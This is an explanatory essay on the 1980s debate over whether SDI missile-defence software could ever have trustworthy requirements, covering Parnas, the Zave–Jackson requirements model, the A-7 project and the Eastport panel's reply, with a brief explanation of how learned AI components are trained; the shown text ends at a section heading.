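# Unknowable requirements: the 1980s case against missile defence software and AI systems trained without written specifications

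## What are requirements, and what was SDI's software required to do?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme of the 1980s that aimed to develop a computer-run defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas and other computer scientists argued that nobody could write trustworthy requirements for the software, because it would first be used against an enemy in the battle itself. Today developers build many artificial intelligence (AI) systems without a complete written specification. They convey what they want through labelled examples, numerical rewards, human ratings or general written principles, and training produces the system's behaviour. Whether this practice avoids the problem raised in 1985 depends on what "requirement" means, and engineers have used the word loosely.

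### Requirement, specification and domain knowledge

Berry (2004), in *Requirements Iceberg*, gives his students the standard definition of "requirement" from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and computer engineers. It covers both a condition that a user needs to achieve an objective and a condition that a system must meet to satisfy a contract or standard. These can be very different. A passenger in a lift needs to arrive safely at the fourth floor, while the lift's controller has to send particular signals to particular switches. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked together on formal methods for software, distinguished the two in a series of papers that began in 1992 and led to "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" in 1997.

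In their scheme a requirement (R) is a condition in the world that the customer wants the system to bring about. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, take one from Jackson's lift: the doors must never be open except when the car is stationary at a floor. The sentence is about doors, cars and floors, and mentions no computer. The computer, for its part, has no contact with any of these things. It reads switches and sends electrical signals, and a specification (S) states how it must behave in those terms alone. For the lift doors, two rules might do:

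- Send the "open" signal only while the floor sensor is on and the motor has been off for at least one second.
- After opening the doors, keep the motor off until 2.25 seconds after the "close" signal.

A programmer could implement both rules without ever having seen a lift. But the rules keep passengers safe only if certain things are true of the building. The floor sensor must be on only when the car is at a floor. The car must come to rest within a second of the motor's stopping, and stay there. The doors must move only on a signal, and they must shut within 2.25 seconds (the closing time is the one that Godfrey and his colleagues give). Facts and assumptions of this sort are the domain knowledge (K). With K and S together, the requirement follows: the doors begin to open only when the car is at rest at a floor, and the car cannot leave until they have shut. Zave and Jackson's relation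 puts this in one line:

K, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that one can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which uses E instead of K, calls this an entailment and distinguishes it from an implication. The implication "if K and S hold, then R holds" would be another claim about lifts, and it might be false. With an entailment, one can deduce R from K and S without knowing anything more about lifts. If an engineer needs an extra fact to deduce the passenger's safety from the controller's signals, that fact should have been in K.

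K also has to describe the world as it will be once the system is running. Jackson points out that a new system sometimes changes its surroundings, such as traffic patterns and human habits, in ways that are very hard to predict. An assumption that was true when the engineers wrote it down can therefore become false because of the system they built.

The same division separates verification from validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. A tester can verify the lift's controller at a bench by feeding it artificial sensor signals and timing its responses. Validation is checking that a system which meets its specification also does what people want in the world. For the lift, someone must time the real doors and watch real passengers, because bench testing would not reveal that the doors in a particular building are slow. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering*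 (2025), a survey of the research, describes validation as highly dependent on domain knowledge.

### How a project fails for want of any one of them

Suppose the door mechanism wears and the doors now take three seconds to close. The controller still passes every test against S, but the car moves off with its doors ajar. The fault is in K. Jackson gives a more serious example from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of an explicit definition of "valve shut" made this mistake easy. One could equally call it false domain knowledge, the assumption that the valve always moves as its electromagnet directs.

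S can be wrong even when everyone has the facts right, as it would be if the second rule said one second instead of 2.25. Sometimes no adequate S exists. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The requirement is easy to state, but buttons and floor sensors cannot distinguish between passengers, so no program connected to them could satisfy it. The customer would have to change the equipment first.

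Finally, R itself may be wrong or incomplete. A lift can meet the requirement about stationary cars and still close its doors on someone's arm if nobody thought to require otherwise. Faulk (1995), in *Software Requirements*, a tutorial for the Naval Research Laboratory, counts this among the essential difficulties of requirements work. Customers start with a general idea of what the software is for, but not a precise understanding of what it must output for every possible input. Errors found late are expensive to fix. Faulk reproduces figures that go back to industry studies of the 1970s, in which an error that costs one or two units to repair during the requirements phase costs about 200 once the system is in maintenance.

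Engineers have some choice in how much they demand of the system and how much they assume about the world (K), though they always have to assume something. Godfrey and colleagues give the example of a traffic light. Its specification is that crossing directions never show green together, and the requirement is that crossing cars never collide. The specification guarantees the requirement only if drivers obey the law. A city that distrusted its drivers could install steel walls that rise from the road on red. It would then need to assume less about drivers, but it would still have to assume that the power supply and the walls work.

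### What SDI was for

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to find a way to render nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, took up the task. By the summer of 1985, SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years on research and testing, and work on a design had only begun (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, *New York Times*).

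A long-range missile's flight has three phases, and SDI's planners wanted to attack in all of them. In the boost phase, which lasts a few minutes, the rocket engines are burning and the warheads are still attached to the missile. In the midcourse phase, the longest, the warheads coast through space, possibly among decoys built to look like them. In the terminal phase, the warheads fall back through the atmosphere towards their targets. Mohr estimated that a whole attack would last perhaps 30 minutes.

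Battle management software would have to coordinate sensors and weapons spread over such distances. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, listed eight functions for it. The software would have to give rapid and reliable warning of an attack, determine the attack's source and likely targets, work out the missiles' trajectories, and distinguish warheads from decoys. It would also have to coordinate interception through the three phases, which included deciding which sensor or weapon was responsible for which target, and control each weapon in detail. Finally, it would have to assess the damage after every attempt to destroy a target, so that another weapon could try again if the attempt had failed.

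Parnas printed this list under the heading of requirements, as most engineers of the time would have done. In Zave and Jackson's later terms, it lies somewhere between a requirement (R) and a specification (S). The requirement is Reagan's wish, or a more exact version of it, such as that no warhead gets through. A specification would have to go much further than the list and state which sensor readings must lead to which commands, and how soon. Connecting the requirement to the specification would take domain knowledge, including how a burning rocket appears to a sensor, how warheads and decoys differ in flight, and how long each weapon needs to aim.

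### Parnas and the panel

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria and one of nine scientists on the SDIO's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. The SDIO had asked the panel to identify the computer science problems that had to be solved to build an effective defence. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter, arguing that the software would never be trustworthy. The other members continued and, as the Eastport group, reached a different conclusion in their report. *American Scientist* published the essays, and *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, reprinted them that December.

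He was a difficult critic for the SDIO to dismiss. He was an American citizen with secret clearances and a consultant to the Navy, and he wrote that, unlike many academic opponents of SDI, he had not previously objected to defence research. He claimed more than 20 years of research in software engineering, including more than eight on real-time software for military aircraft (real-time software must produce its answers by fixed deadlines). He relied on experience from before he joined the panel, much of it with one aircraft, and according to Mohr's report, he reached his conclusions after only the panel's first meeting.

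### The A-7 requirements document

In 1977 the managers of two Navy research centres asked Parnas to show that the methods academics recommended would work on real military software, by building a second version of an existing Navy program that the Navy could compare with the original. They chose a program that ran on the A-7, a light attack aircraft. The program calculated the aircraft's position, speed and heading, gave the pilot steering cues, and worked out when to release weapons. It was small by later standards, at about 12,000 instructions, but it took in 70 separate items of data and put out 95.

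The new program had to do exactly what the old one did, and no document stated what that was. *Specifying Software Requirements for Complex Systems* (Heninger, 1980) describes how Heninger, Parnas and two colleagues developed techniques for writing such a document. The job was surprisingly difficult, even with a working program and experienced maintenance staff to consult. None of the existing documents was entirely accurate, no one person could answer every question, and different people sometimes gave different answers. For some points, the team had to experiment with the running system. After about 17 person-months developing and applying the techniques, the team had reduced several shelves of documentation to one 500-page volume.

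The team avoided prose where it could and used tables designed to expose gaps. One table covers the flight path marker, a symbol on the pilot's display that normally shows the aircraft's direction of movement. Each row covers one or more modes of the system and lists conditions, exactly one of which must be true at any moment. In the inertial navigation mode, for instance, both coordinates of the marker are zero if the aircraft is on the ground and are calculated from the aircraft's velocity if it is airborne. An aircraft is always either on the ground or airborne, so a reviewer can confirm that the row is complete without understanding navigation.

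Most of this is S in the sense used above, but it occasionally refers to the world outside the software. For example, one output has to change when the aircraft crosses 70 degrees of latitude, and the programmer must decide how the program is to detect the crossing. The document recorded K separately. The team described every sensor and switch, and listed fundamental assumptions that they thought would always hold. When they showed the list to the people who maintained the program, the maintainers rejected all but four of the assumptions, and the team moved the rejected ones to a list of possible changes. The team knew the aircraft well, but had still been relying on beliefs that a single meeting could overturn.

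A group around Parnas had produced complete and precise requirements for a military program, which is good evidence that engineers could deliver what he was asking for, though the case was a favourable one. Heninger states that the team could give an exact description of acceptable behaviour because others had already made all the decisions about the program's external connections, and that a document for a new system would have to be less specific. Faulk goes further. He thinks a detailed understanding at the outset is unachievable unless the new system simply reconstructs an old one. Parnas also reported in 1985 that the rebuilding of the A-7 program, planned for two to four years, was still going on and had not yet shown that the methods lead to reliable code within the aircraft's limits of memory and time.

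### How a learned component gets its behaviour

A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training, unlike the A-7's software, which followed rules that people wrote. Suppose a lift company wants a camera to detect whether someone is standing in the doorway. It collects many photographs of doorways and pays people to label each one "occupied" or "clear". The component is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the output with the label, and computes a number, called the loss, that is larger the worse the match. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. In symbols, for n photographs x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, it looks for parameters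 θ that minimise the average loss, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), where f is the function and L is the loss for one photograph. The company then uses the trained function on doorways that were not in the collection.

Labels suit tasks in which a person can supply the right answer for each example. For a task such as deciding where idle lifts should wait, people may not know the right answer but can easily score the results. The company can write a reward function, a rule that scores the system's behaviour, for example by deducting a point for each second a passenger waits. The system tries different actions, usually in simulation, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to higher total scores more likely. When the score is also hard to write down, as with the quality of a written answer, developers ask people which of two outputs is better and train a second component,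 the reward model, to predict their choices. Its predictions then serve as the reward. In all three methods, people supply examples, scores or comparisons, but nobody writes down the rule the finished component uses to tell an occupied doorway from an empty one or to choose a floor to wait at.

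## Why did critics say nobody could state correct requirements for SDI?

The A-7 team could consult a working program and the people who maintained it. SDI's battle management software had no earlier version, and the objects it would have to recognise belonged to the Soviet Union. Parnas based his argument on these facts, mainly in the second of his eight essays, which lists six characteristics of the proposed software and draws a consequence from each. The software might conceivably have worked, but Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have good reason to believe beforehand that it would.

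### What the programmers would have had to assume

Parnas began by arguing that the software had to track warheads whose flight characteristics the American side could not know with certainty before the battle, and distinguish them from equally unfamiliar decoys. He named three parts of fire-control code, which aims and fires weapons, where programmers have to make assumptions about these targets. The recognition algorithm sorts objects by their sensor readings, so programmers need some idea of how a warhead appears to the sensor. The sampling period, the interval between measurements, will be too long if a target moves in ways they did not expect. Noise filtering removes fluctuations that they take to be sensor error, and it may remove a real movement that looks like error. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors" if programmers made these choices without knowing the enemy's weapons, or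 if they knew that the enemy could change them on the day.

Anyone writing the requirements would also have had to make assumptions about which parts of the defence were still working. The software would run on a network of computers, sensors and weapons, and an attacker would try to destroy these and cut the links between them. Engineers can write "fail-soft" software, which carries on at reduced capacity when components break. But Parnas had seen it succeed only where past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He judged that SDI met none of these conditions. Independence matters because backups are much less useful if the same cause can disable them all. If each of three relay satellites has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of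 losing all three is one in a million. That calculation no longer applies when an attacker who has worked out how to destroy one satellite can probably destroy the other two.

The amount of computing needed was uncertain for a similar reason. Such software consists mostly of tasks that repeat at fixed intervals, and programmers often schedule them in advance for the heaviest load they expect. Suppose a computer needs one millisecond to update the track of one object and must update every track twice a second. It can follow 500 objects, but with 600 it falls behind. Its designers therefore need an upper limit on the number of objects, but the attacker decides how many to launch. Parnas thought that designers could not predict even the worst case with any confidence. Military systems had already performed poorly under heavy loads. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense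 Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes an exercise with a worldwide military message network. The network had handled routine traffic well, but its performance dropped sharply when additional regional centres joined.

Some of the unknowns concerned the American system itself. The SDIO had not settled the characteristics of its sensors and weapons, and Parnas expected these to keep changing for many years after deployment. Most of the sensors and weapons would need large programs of their own, which their developers could modify independently, and the battle management software would have to work with all of them.

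### A worked example

A simple case with invented numbers shows how a false assumption can defeat a correct program. An attack consists of 1,000 warheads and 9,000 decoys. The defence has 1,500 interceptors, each of which always destroys its target, and the requirement (R) is that no more than 50 warheads get through. Intelligence reports describe the decoys as light balloons that cool quickly in space. The specification (S) therefore tells the program to measure each object's temperature twice, a minute apart, and to discard any object that has cooled by more than a stated amount. It must assign interceptors to the remaining objects for as long as the interceptors last. According to the domain knowledge (K), 95% of warheads cool slowly enough to pass this filter, but only 2% of decoys do. The number of objects that need interceptors is then:

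0.95 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000 = 950 + 180 = 1,130

The defence has enough interceptors for all of them. The 50 warheads that the filter wrongly discards get through, and the defence just meets the requirement.

On the day, the attacker has put a small heater in each balloon, and 60% of the decoys pass:

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.60 × 9,000 = 950 + 5,400 = 6,350

There is now less than one interceptor for every four objects. If the defence fires at them in no particular order, it destroys about 224 warheads, and about 776 get through. Yet the program has met every requirement in S. It measured the temperatures, applied the stated limit correctly and used every interceptor, so a tester who compared its records with S would find no fault.

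The program did violate the rule "pass no more than 2% of decoys", but that rule could not serve as S. It is not a specification in Zave and Jackson's sense, because the program receives temperatures and no input tells it which objects are decoys. A stricter temperature limit might help, but it would also discard more warheads. If the heated balloons cool exactly as warheads do, no limit helps. One object in ten is a warhead, so 1,500 interceptors would then destroy about 150 warheads wherever the designers set the limit. The designers would need a different sensor, much as the lift's owner needed different equipment to tell one passenger from another.

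A real dispute over decoy discrimination later produced a similar verdict. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide for teaching the SDI software debate, describes the case of Nira Schwartz, a whistle-blower who alleged that the contractor TRW knew its software for separating warheads from decoys performed far worse than the government had been told. One Pentagon criminal investigator agreed that the technology did not work. But a team set up to examine the allegations found that the programs were well designed and worked properly, provided the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Bowyer regards this proviso as the weakness that Parnas had pointed out.

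### Which parts of the argument need an enemy?

Bowyer suggests that the essence of Parnas's case is that the specifications are inherently unknown, so nobody can know whether they have written the desired system. But "unknown" covers several claims that rest on different evidence, and only some of them depend on having an enemy.

New engineering projects normally lack some facts, even when they have no opponent. The designers of the first spacecraft to land on a planet may not know how firm the ground is. They can send a probe to find out, and measuring the ground will not change it. Some of the unknowns Parnas listed were of this kind. A Soviet warhead already in service in 1985 had a definite weight and shape, which American intelligence might have discovered, although secrecy made such facts harder to get.

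The attacker can also choose how to attack after seeing the defence. This is a separate problem, and it arises only when there is an enemy. Until the attacker decides which decoys to launch, there is no fact about which ones the defence will face, and even a perfect report on last year's decoys may be wrong by the time of the attack. Jackson's warning that a new system can change its surroundings describes a related but milder problem. Drivers adapt to a new traffic light, but they do not study it for ways to make its designers' assumptions false. Bowyer draws the same contrast with the Moon landings, which a congressman had cited in answer to critics of missile defence. The Moon programme had to overcome natural obstacles, but no opponent was trying to defeat it.

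Programmers can know the facts even when their system faces an opponent. Those who write a chess program, for example, know the starting position and every legal move. Bowyer compares six kinds of computer system and finds that three face an adversary with a motive to fool them: chess programs, fighter jets and SDI. He also asks whether the adversary controls the starting conditions, and answers with an unqualified yes only for SDI.

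According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that engineers could build reliable software if they knew all the requirements and could control and predict its behaviour. He said that they could do so for the telephone system, but that Soviet strategy and tactics controlled the requirements for SDI. In Zave and Jackson's terms, it would be more exact to say that the Soviets controlled K, the facts about the system's environment. The requirement that no warhead get through stays the same whatever decoys they build, and the specification, S, may have to change only because K has.

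This reading fits a comparison that Adams reproduces from the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. In it, the telephone system has both stable requirements and a predictable environment, SDI has neither, and Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence that protected only selected sites, has only stable requirements. So engineers can apparently write stable requirements for a weapon that faces an enemy without knowing whether the enemy will behave as those requirements assume.

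### Decisions that nobody had made

After his work on the A-7 document, Parnas thought the hard part was making the decisions that go into such a document, not writing them down. He wrote that engineers often cannot make these decisions "until we can play with the system", and find it easy only when they have built something similar before. This claim applies to any new system. The Navy project had met the same difficulty in a design problem that involved no enemy. The team had unexpected trouble designing a module to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had experience of designing one. Parnas said there was no body of experience at all for SDI battle management.

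Herbert Lin was already making a related case when Parnas resigned. His 1985 report for the Center for International Studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Software for ballistic missile defense*, revised a widely circulated draft from that February, in whose title he had asked whether the problem was insoluble. That December he published an article in *Scientific American*, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*. Adams, who appears to follow this article in describing the planning stage, says the developers' task would be relatively simple if the mission were to shoot down Soviet missiles and no other missiles existed. In practice they must also specify how the software should distinguish Soviet missiles from others, and what it should do about a Soviet missile heading for East Germany. They have to try to predict every such contingency and decide on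 a response, but they may fail to foresee some.

Unlike the heated balloons, the East German case would remain a problem even if the sensors worked perfectly and the software correctly identified the missile and predicted where it would land. East Germany was a Soviet ally, so the software would still need to be told whether the United States wanted to use its interceptors there. Facts about missiles can't settle this, so somebody with authority has to decide, and may never have considered the case. The missing information therefore belongs to R. A general rule to shoot at every rising missile would settle the matter, but the software might then attack a rocket carrying a satellite. This kind of gap exists even without an enemy, though an enemy could exploit it.

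### A count of requirements faults

Parnas and Lin argued mostly from experience and principle, but some numbers were available from an earlier missile defence project. In *Software Requirements: Are They Really a Problem?* (1976), Bell and Thayer of TRW examined the records of the System Technology Program, a real-time missile defence system of about a million machine instructions. The system's specification ran to 2,500 pages and about 8,248 paragraphs of requirements and supporting text, and the project held major reviews of it in 1973 and 1975. Reviewers who found a significant fault wrote a problem report, and a control board checked that the problem was real. People who knew the project then read the reports and sorted the problems into categories.

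The two reviews produced 722 reports describing 972 separate problems, about one for every eight or nine paragraphs. Incorrect requirements were the largest category in both reviews, at more than 30% of the total. Unclear requirements fell from 25.4% of the problems in 1973 to 9.3% in 1975, which Bell and Thayer attributed to experience. Among the incorrect requirements, reviewers mostly objected early on to what the software was supposed to do, and later to how well it was supposed to do it. Some of the detailed categories concern S, such as a processing step that is missing or impossible to carry out in time, and others concern K, such as a wrong description of the physical situation the software has to model.

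Bell and Thayer thought some of these faults were serious enough to make the system useless against a *known* threat. They gave timing as an example. A design may respond fast enough to the normal signals described in its requirements, but unusual signals may prove frequent, or arrive in an unlucky order, and slow the whole system down. The designers of individual modules can hardly allow for sequences that aren't in the requirements.

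For comparison, they studied a graduate class at the University of California, Los Angeles, taught by the software engineer Barry Boehm. One team of students turned a one-paragraph request for a student employment system into 48 pages of requirements, which experienced TRW staff thought better than most. Another team tried to design the system from them and filed 20 reports describing 32 problems. Boehm, who watched the two teams meet, estimated that there were more than 50, or over one per page.

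An employment service has no enemy and few functions, yet its requirements had more recorded faults per page than those of the missile defence system. The ratio is only rough evidence, because Bell and Thayer called faults per page a suspect measure, and the students were designing from their document while the missile project's figures come from formal reviews. But the comparison does support Parnas's view that requirements decisions are hard in any new system. It provides very little evidence about the difficulty of planning for an enemy who changes tactics, because reviewers can report a false assumption only if one of them knows it is false. If all the reviewers believed that decoys were unheated balloons, for example, none of them would report that assumption as a fault.

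The study is also limited by its records, which describe symptoms but seldom causes, and so do not show how many faults came from ignorance of the threat. Bell and Thayer noted that requirements changed both because the perceived threat changed and because the developers learned more about the problem, but they did not count these changes separately. They also thought their figures made requirements look better than they usually are, since only an unusually disciplined project keeps such records. However, TRW was developing better requirements techniques under contract to the Army's missile defence research centre, and a finding that requirements were a serious problem supported that work. The results for reviews were partly encouraging, since reviews caught hundreds of faults before the system went into operation.

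### Checking a specification against a war

Even a complete specification for SDI would have needed validation, and Parnas saw no way to validate it. He knew of no large software system that had been installed without extensive testing under realistic conditions. Minor changes to a military aircraft's software required ground tests and then flight tests that could approximate battle conditions, yet errors still appeared in combat. Programmers then corrected them on the spot. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. Parnas believed that software becomes reliable only through such repairs. SDI's software could not be tested realistically beforehand, and the war would end before anyone could fix it.

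This claim does not depend on an enemy either. The landing software of the first probe to another planet also has its first full trial when it is used. But an enemy makes the difficulty much harder to get round, because a realistic test of SDI would have to include the attacker's actual plan. Testers can build and fly decoys, but they have to guess what the attacker will use. By 2002 American testers had not seriously tried even that. Bowyer quotes an assessment that the United States had attempted 20 direct-hit interceptions in the previous 15 years and succeeded in six, with no real attempt against targets that used decoys or other countermeasures.

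Changing the software once the enemy's methods become clear does not restore confidence in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses* argues that software proven on a test range does not stay proven when its developers adapt it for the battlefield. Each adaptation produces a program that has not been through the old tests. Adams cites an estimate that an attempt to fix a known error has a 5% to 50% chance of introducing another.

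The four claims are much more damaging together than separately. Engineers can usually measure facts they lack, and they can gain experience by building a first version, watching people use it and revising the requirements. With SDI, the attacker could make the measurements out of date, and the first real use would be in a war. In a *Technology Review* article that Adams quotes, Lin asked how much confidence the public should have in a system that nobody could test in operation and no single person could understand, and answered that it might be "very little".

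### Proofs and automatic programming

Mathematical proof might provide the confidence that testing could not. Programs are mathematical objects, and researchers had been working for about 25 years on proving that programs meet their specifications. A proof covers every possible input, including those no tester would think to try, so it seems well suited to a system that nobody can test realistically.

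Parnas had practical objections to proving SDI's software correct. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that carried out easily defined mathematical tasks, while Adams reports that a 1983 government study estimated SDI's software at 10 million lines. Long proofs that only their author reads tend to contain mistakes. SDI's software also had to keep working after part of its equipment was destroyed. In 20 years, Parnas had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. All these objections concern the proof techniques of the time, and better tools might have weakened them.

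His other objection, which does not depend on tools, is that a proof needs a specification to prove the program against, and SDI had none. If somebody wrote one in formal notation, it might be wrong or incomplete, and no proof could show that a program satisfying it would do what people expected. In the decoy example, a mathematician could prove that the program discards exactly those objects that cool by more than the stated amount, and that R follows from K and S. Both proofs would still be valid on the day of the heated balloons, but K would be false, so nobody could rely on the second proof to know how many warheads would get through.

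Automatic programming promised to remove programmers' mistakes by having a computer produce the program from a specification. Parnas had heard such promises throughout his career. He traced the term to a 1940s paper, where it meant a system that punched the right holes in a paper tape when the programmer typed a short code. People later used it for languages such as FORTRAN. Parnas thought it had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than the ones then available. If a specification describes a procedure step by step, writing it is already programming. If it describes only the desired result, a computer can sometimes find a program, but usually one too inefficient for a system with strict deadlines. People also make mistakes when they write this second kind of specification.

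Parnas believed that even a perfect automatic programmer would not have solved SDI's main difficulty, because nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification. Given the rule about cooling, it would produce a fast, bug-free filter, but 60% of the heated balloons would still pass through.

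## How did SDI's supporters answer, and did the answer hold?

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and reported in December. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that the necessary computers and battle management software were within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. The members still called battle management the paramount problem of strategic defence, and they accepted much of what Parnas had said. They expected software of this size to contain errors, and they did not think that program proofs, automatic programming or artificial intelligence would be enough on their own. They disagreed with him mainly about how much engineers have to know before they start building.

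### An objective without requirements

The panel wanted the armed services to state what they needed from a strategic defence, and reported that they had not yet done so. Contractors studying possible designs for the SDIO had fallen back on the Fletcher Report, an earlier government study, although its volume on battle management carried a warning that it was not a design manual. The gap did not alarm the panel, which thought the objective was clear and that research should explore the means as freely as possible. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the panel considered the requirements (R) settled and expected research to find the specification (S).

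R was less settled than that. The panel left open how far the defence should prepare for attacks on its own satellites, a question it considered outside its expertise. It expected the first deployments to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less sure of an attack's outcome, but not to be "near-perfect". This was a much weaker requirement than Reagan's. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later wanted the first phase to destroy at least 30% of the warheads in a massive attack, according to Kim Holmes's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI.

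A lower goal leaves more room for error, but the designers still need to know what the defence will be shooting at. In the heated-balloon example, the defence stopped about 224 of 1,000 warheads, so it would have missed the 30% goal too, even though its interceptors never failed.

### Prototypes in place of a specification

Textbooks of the time often showed a software project as a waterfall, flowing from requirements to design, code, testing and delivery without turning back. The Eastport Study Group considered this a misconception, because in real projects any stage can send the developers back to an earlier one. It recommended that the SDIO pay for several rival prototypes of the battle management software, each starting at about 25 person-years of work, and let the contractors choose their own methods. The group said the contracts should resemble research contracts because "The government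 does not know exactly what it wants".

Each prototype would be an attempt to state the specification. If simulated attacks showed that the specification was wrong or incomplete, the developers would revise it or start again, and they should feel free to report that the SDIO had posed the problem badly. Revision would continue after deployment. The panel wanted an "open system", in which engineers could add or replace sensors, weapons and programs without disturbing the rest, because enemy countermeasures are hard to predict and new sensors often surprise their builders.

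Prototyping is a good answer to part of Parnas's argument, since it gives engineers a system to experiment with, which he thought they often needed. Someone watching a simulated battle might well notice that no rule covers a missile heading for East Germany, and could ask a person with the authority to decide. Prototypes can expose such missing decisions wherever the attack data come from, but they can correct false beliefs about Soviet decoys only if something in the process behaves as Soviet decoys would.

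### Giving up tight coordination

The panel relied more on the design of the whole defence than on software techniques. The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition that would cost less than 5% of the total. They also stayed close to the Fletcher Report's model, in which every sensor and weapon has all the information that might be relevant to it. The panel thought that nobody could write or adequately test the software for such a system.

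It proposed a structure more like an army's chain of command. Sensors and weapons that happened to be near each other in orbit would form a battle group. Permission to fire would still come from the top, but each group would track the missiles in its own area, choose its own targets, and send only a summary to the level above. This is feasible because missiles move very slowly compared with radio signals, so a platform does not immediately need details of events far beyond its range. Sensors within a group might exchange measurements every hundredth of a second, while the defence as a whole might update its overall picture once a second.

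Platforms that choose targets separately waste shots, because two may fire at the same missile and ignore another. The panel estimated, from a preliminary analysis and some simulations of the boost phase, that independent platforms would need only about 20% more shots than perfectly coordinated ones to destroy the same number of missiles. It considered the extra shots well worth it. Designers would be tempted to save on expensive weapons by writing cleverer programs, and the panel warned that the country could end up with a cheaper system that did not work.

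The 20% figure needs more support than the panel gave it. Suppose 100 platforms each fire once at a missile picked at random from 100. Each missile escapes with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so about 37 missiles escape. Platforms do much better if they pick nearby missiles, or check which ones have survived before firing again, but the panel said only that the platforms chose targets independently, using local sensor data. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study ordered by Congress, remarked that nobody had released the analysis and assumptions behind the figure.

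The estimate also covers only the boost phase, when the targets are burning rockets that sensors find easily. In midcourse, when the decoys are flying, the panel wanted to keep some coordination between groups, for example to stop too many warheads from converging on one area. It thought this coordination could substantially reduce the number of warheads that got through, but acknowledged that developers would have to rely on simulation to test it.

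### What a test of one part shows

Loose coordination leaves less to specify, because nobody has to write rules that keep a single database of targets consistent across the whole defence. An error in one battle group should also affect only that group. This independence let the panel answer the objection that nobody could test the system realistically. The United States had never tested a full-scale nuclear attack either, but it had tested individual missiles. If one type of missile has been on target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of those missiles to work, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If battle groups are equally independent, developers can test one and draw conclusions about them all.

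But groups that never interfere with each other can still fail together. If the earlier example is divided among ten groups, each has 150 interceptors and faces 100 warheads and 900 decoys. In a test with ordinary balloons, 95 + 18 = 113 objects get through each group's temperature filter, so every group has enough interceptors and could pass the test. In the battle, with heated balloons, 95 + 540 = 635 objects get through each filter, and each group destroys about 22 warheads. The total is still about 224, because all ten groups depend on the same assumption about balloons.

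As a partial remedy, the panel wanted different companies to build different parts of the defence, so that an enemy who found a weakness in one part would not have found it in all. If some parts measured something other than temperature, the heaters might fool only the rest. The panel also recommended research on having several teams write programs to the same specification, with the system selecting an answer from their outputs. That can catch one team's slip, but all the programs would inherit a mistake in the specification. Companies that work from the same intelligence about Soviet decoys could likewise all repeat its errors, so the benefit of using different companies depends on what they have in common.

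### Unknown requirements and program size

*Computing for SDI* (1985) is a set of rough drafts from the files of John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found artificial intelligence research. The drafts date from the month after Parnas resigned and reply to scientists who said that SDI's programs could not, even in principle, be made reliable. They argue that no principle of computer science limits the size of a reliable program. They add that the requirements were completely unknown because they depended on sensors and weapons still at the research stage, so the often-quoted estimate of 10 million instructions was "as good or bad as any other".

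Later estimates support McCarthy's side on this point. The Office of Technology Assessment found that estimates for the battle management software ranged from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems. A size estimate depends more on the assumed design than on missile defence in general.

However, unknown requirements make optimistic forecasts as unreliable as pessimistic ones, and the drafts also claim that a determined effort by first-class people had "excellent chances of success". Parnas's case didn't depend on size either. The temperature filter is a very short program, and it fails because of a false assumption. The drafts come closest to this issue when they say that the programs must adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons, which makes mathematical verification especially important. They note that verification would require the simulated environment to be written as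 a program too. Such a proof would show that the software defeats the enemy described in that program, but a real attacker may behave differently.

The drafts cite the telephone network as evidence that large programs can work first time. According to the drafts, AT&T's electronic switching program was about 10 million instructions long and worked when it was turned on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. People who designed and maintained switching systems at AT&T's Bell Laboratories gave Congress a different account, in a letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes. They wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, and that new software arrived with about one error per thousand lines. The network could tolerate this because engineers could route calls around a faulty exchange while they repaired it.

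### The Safeguard precedent

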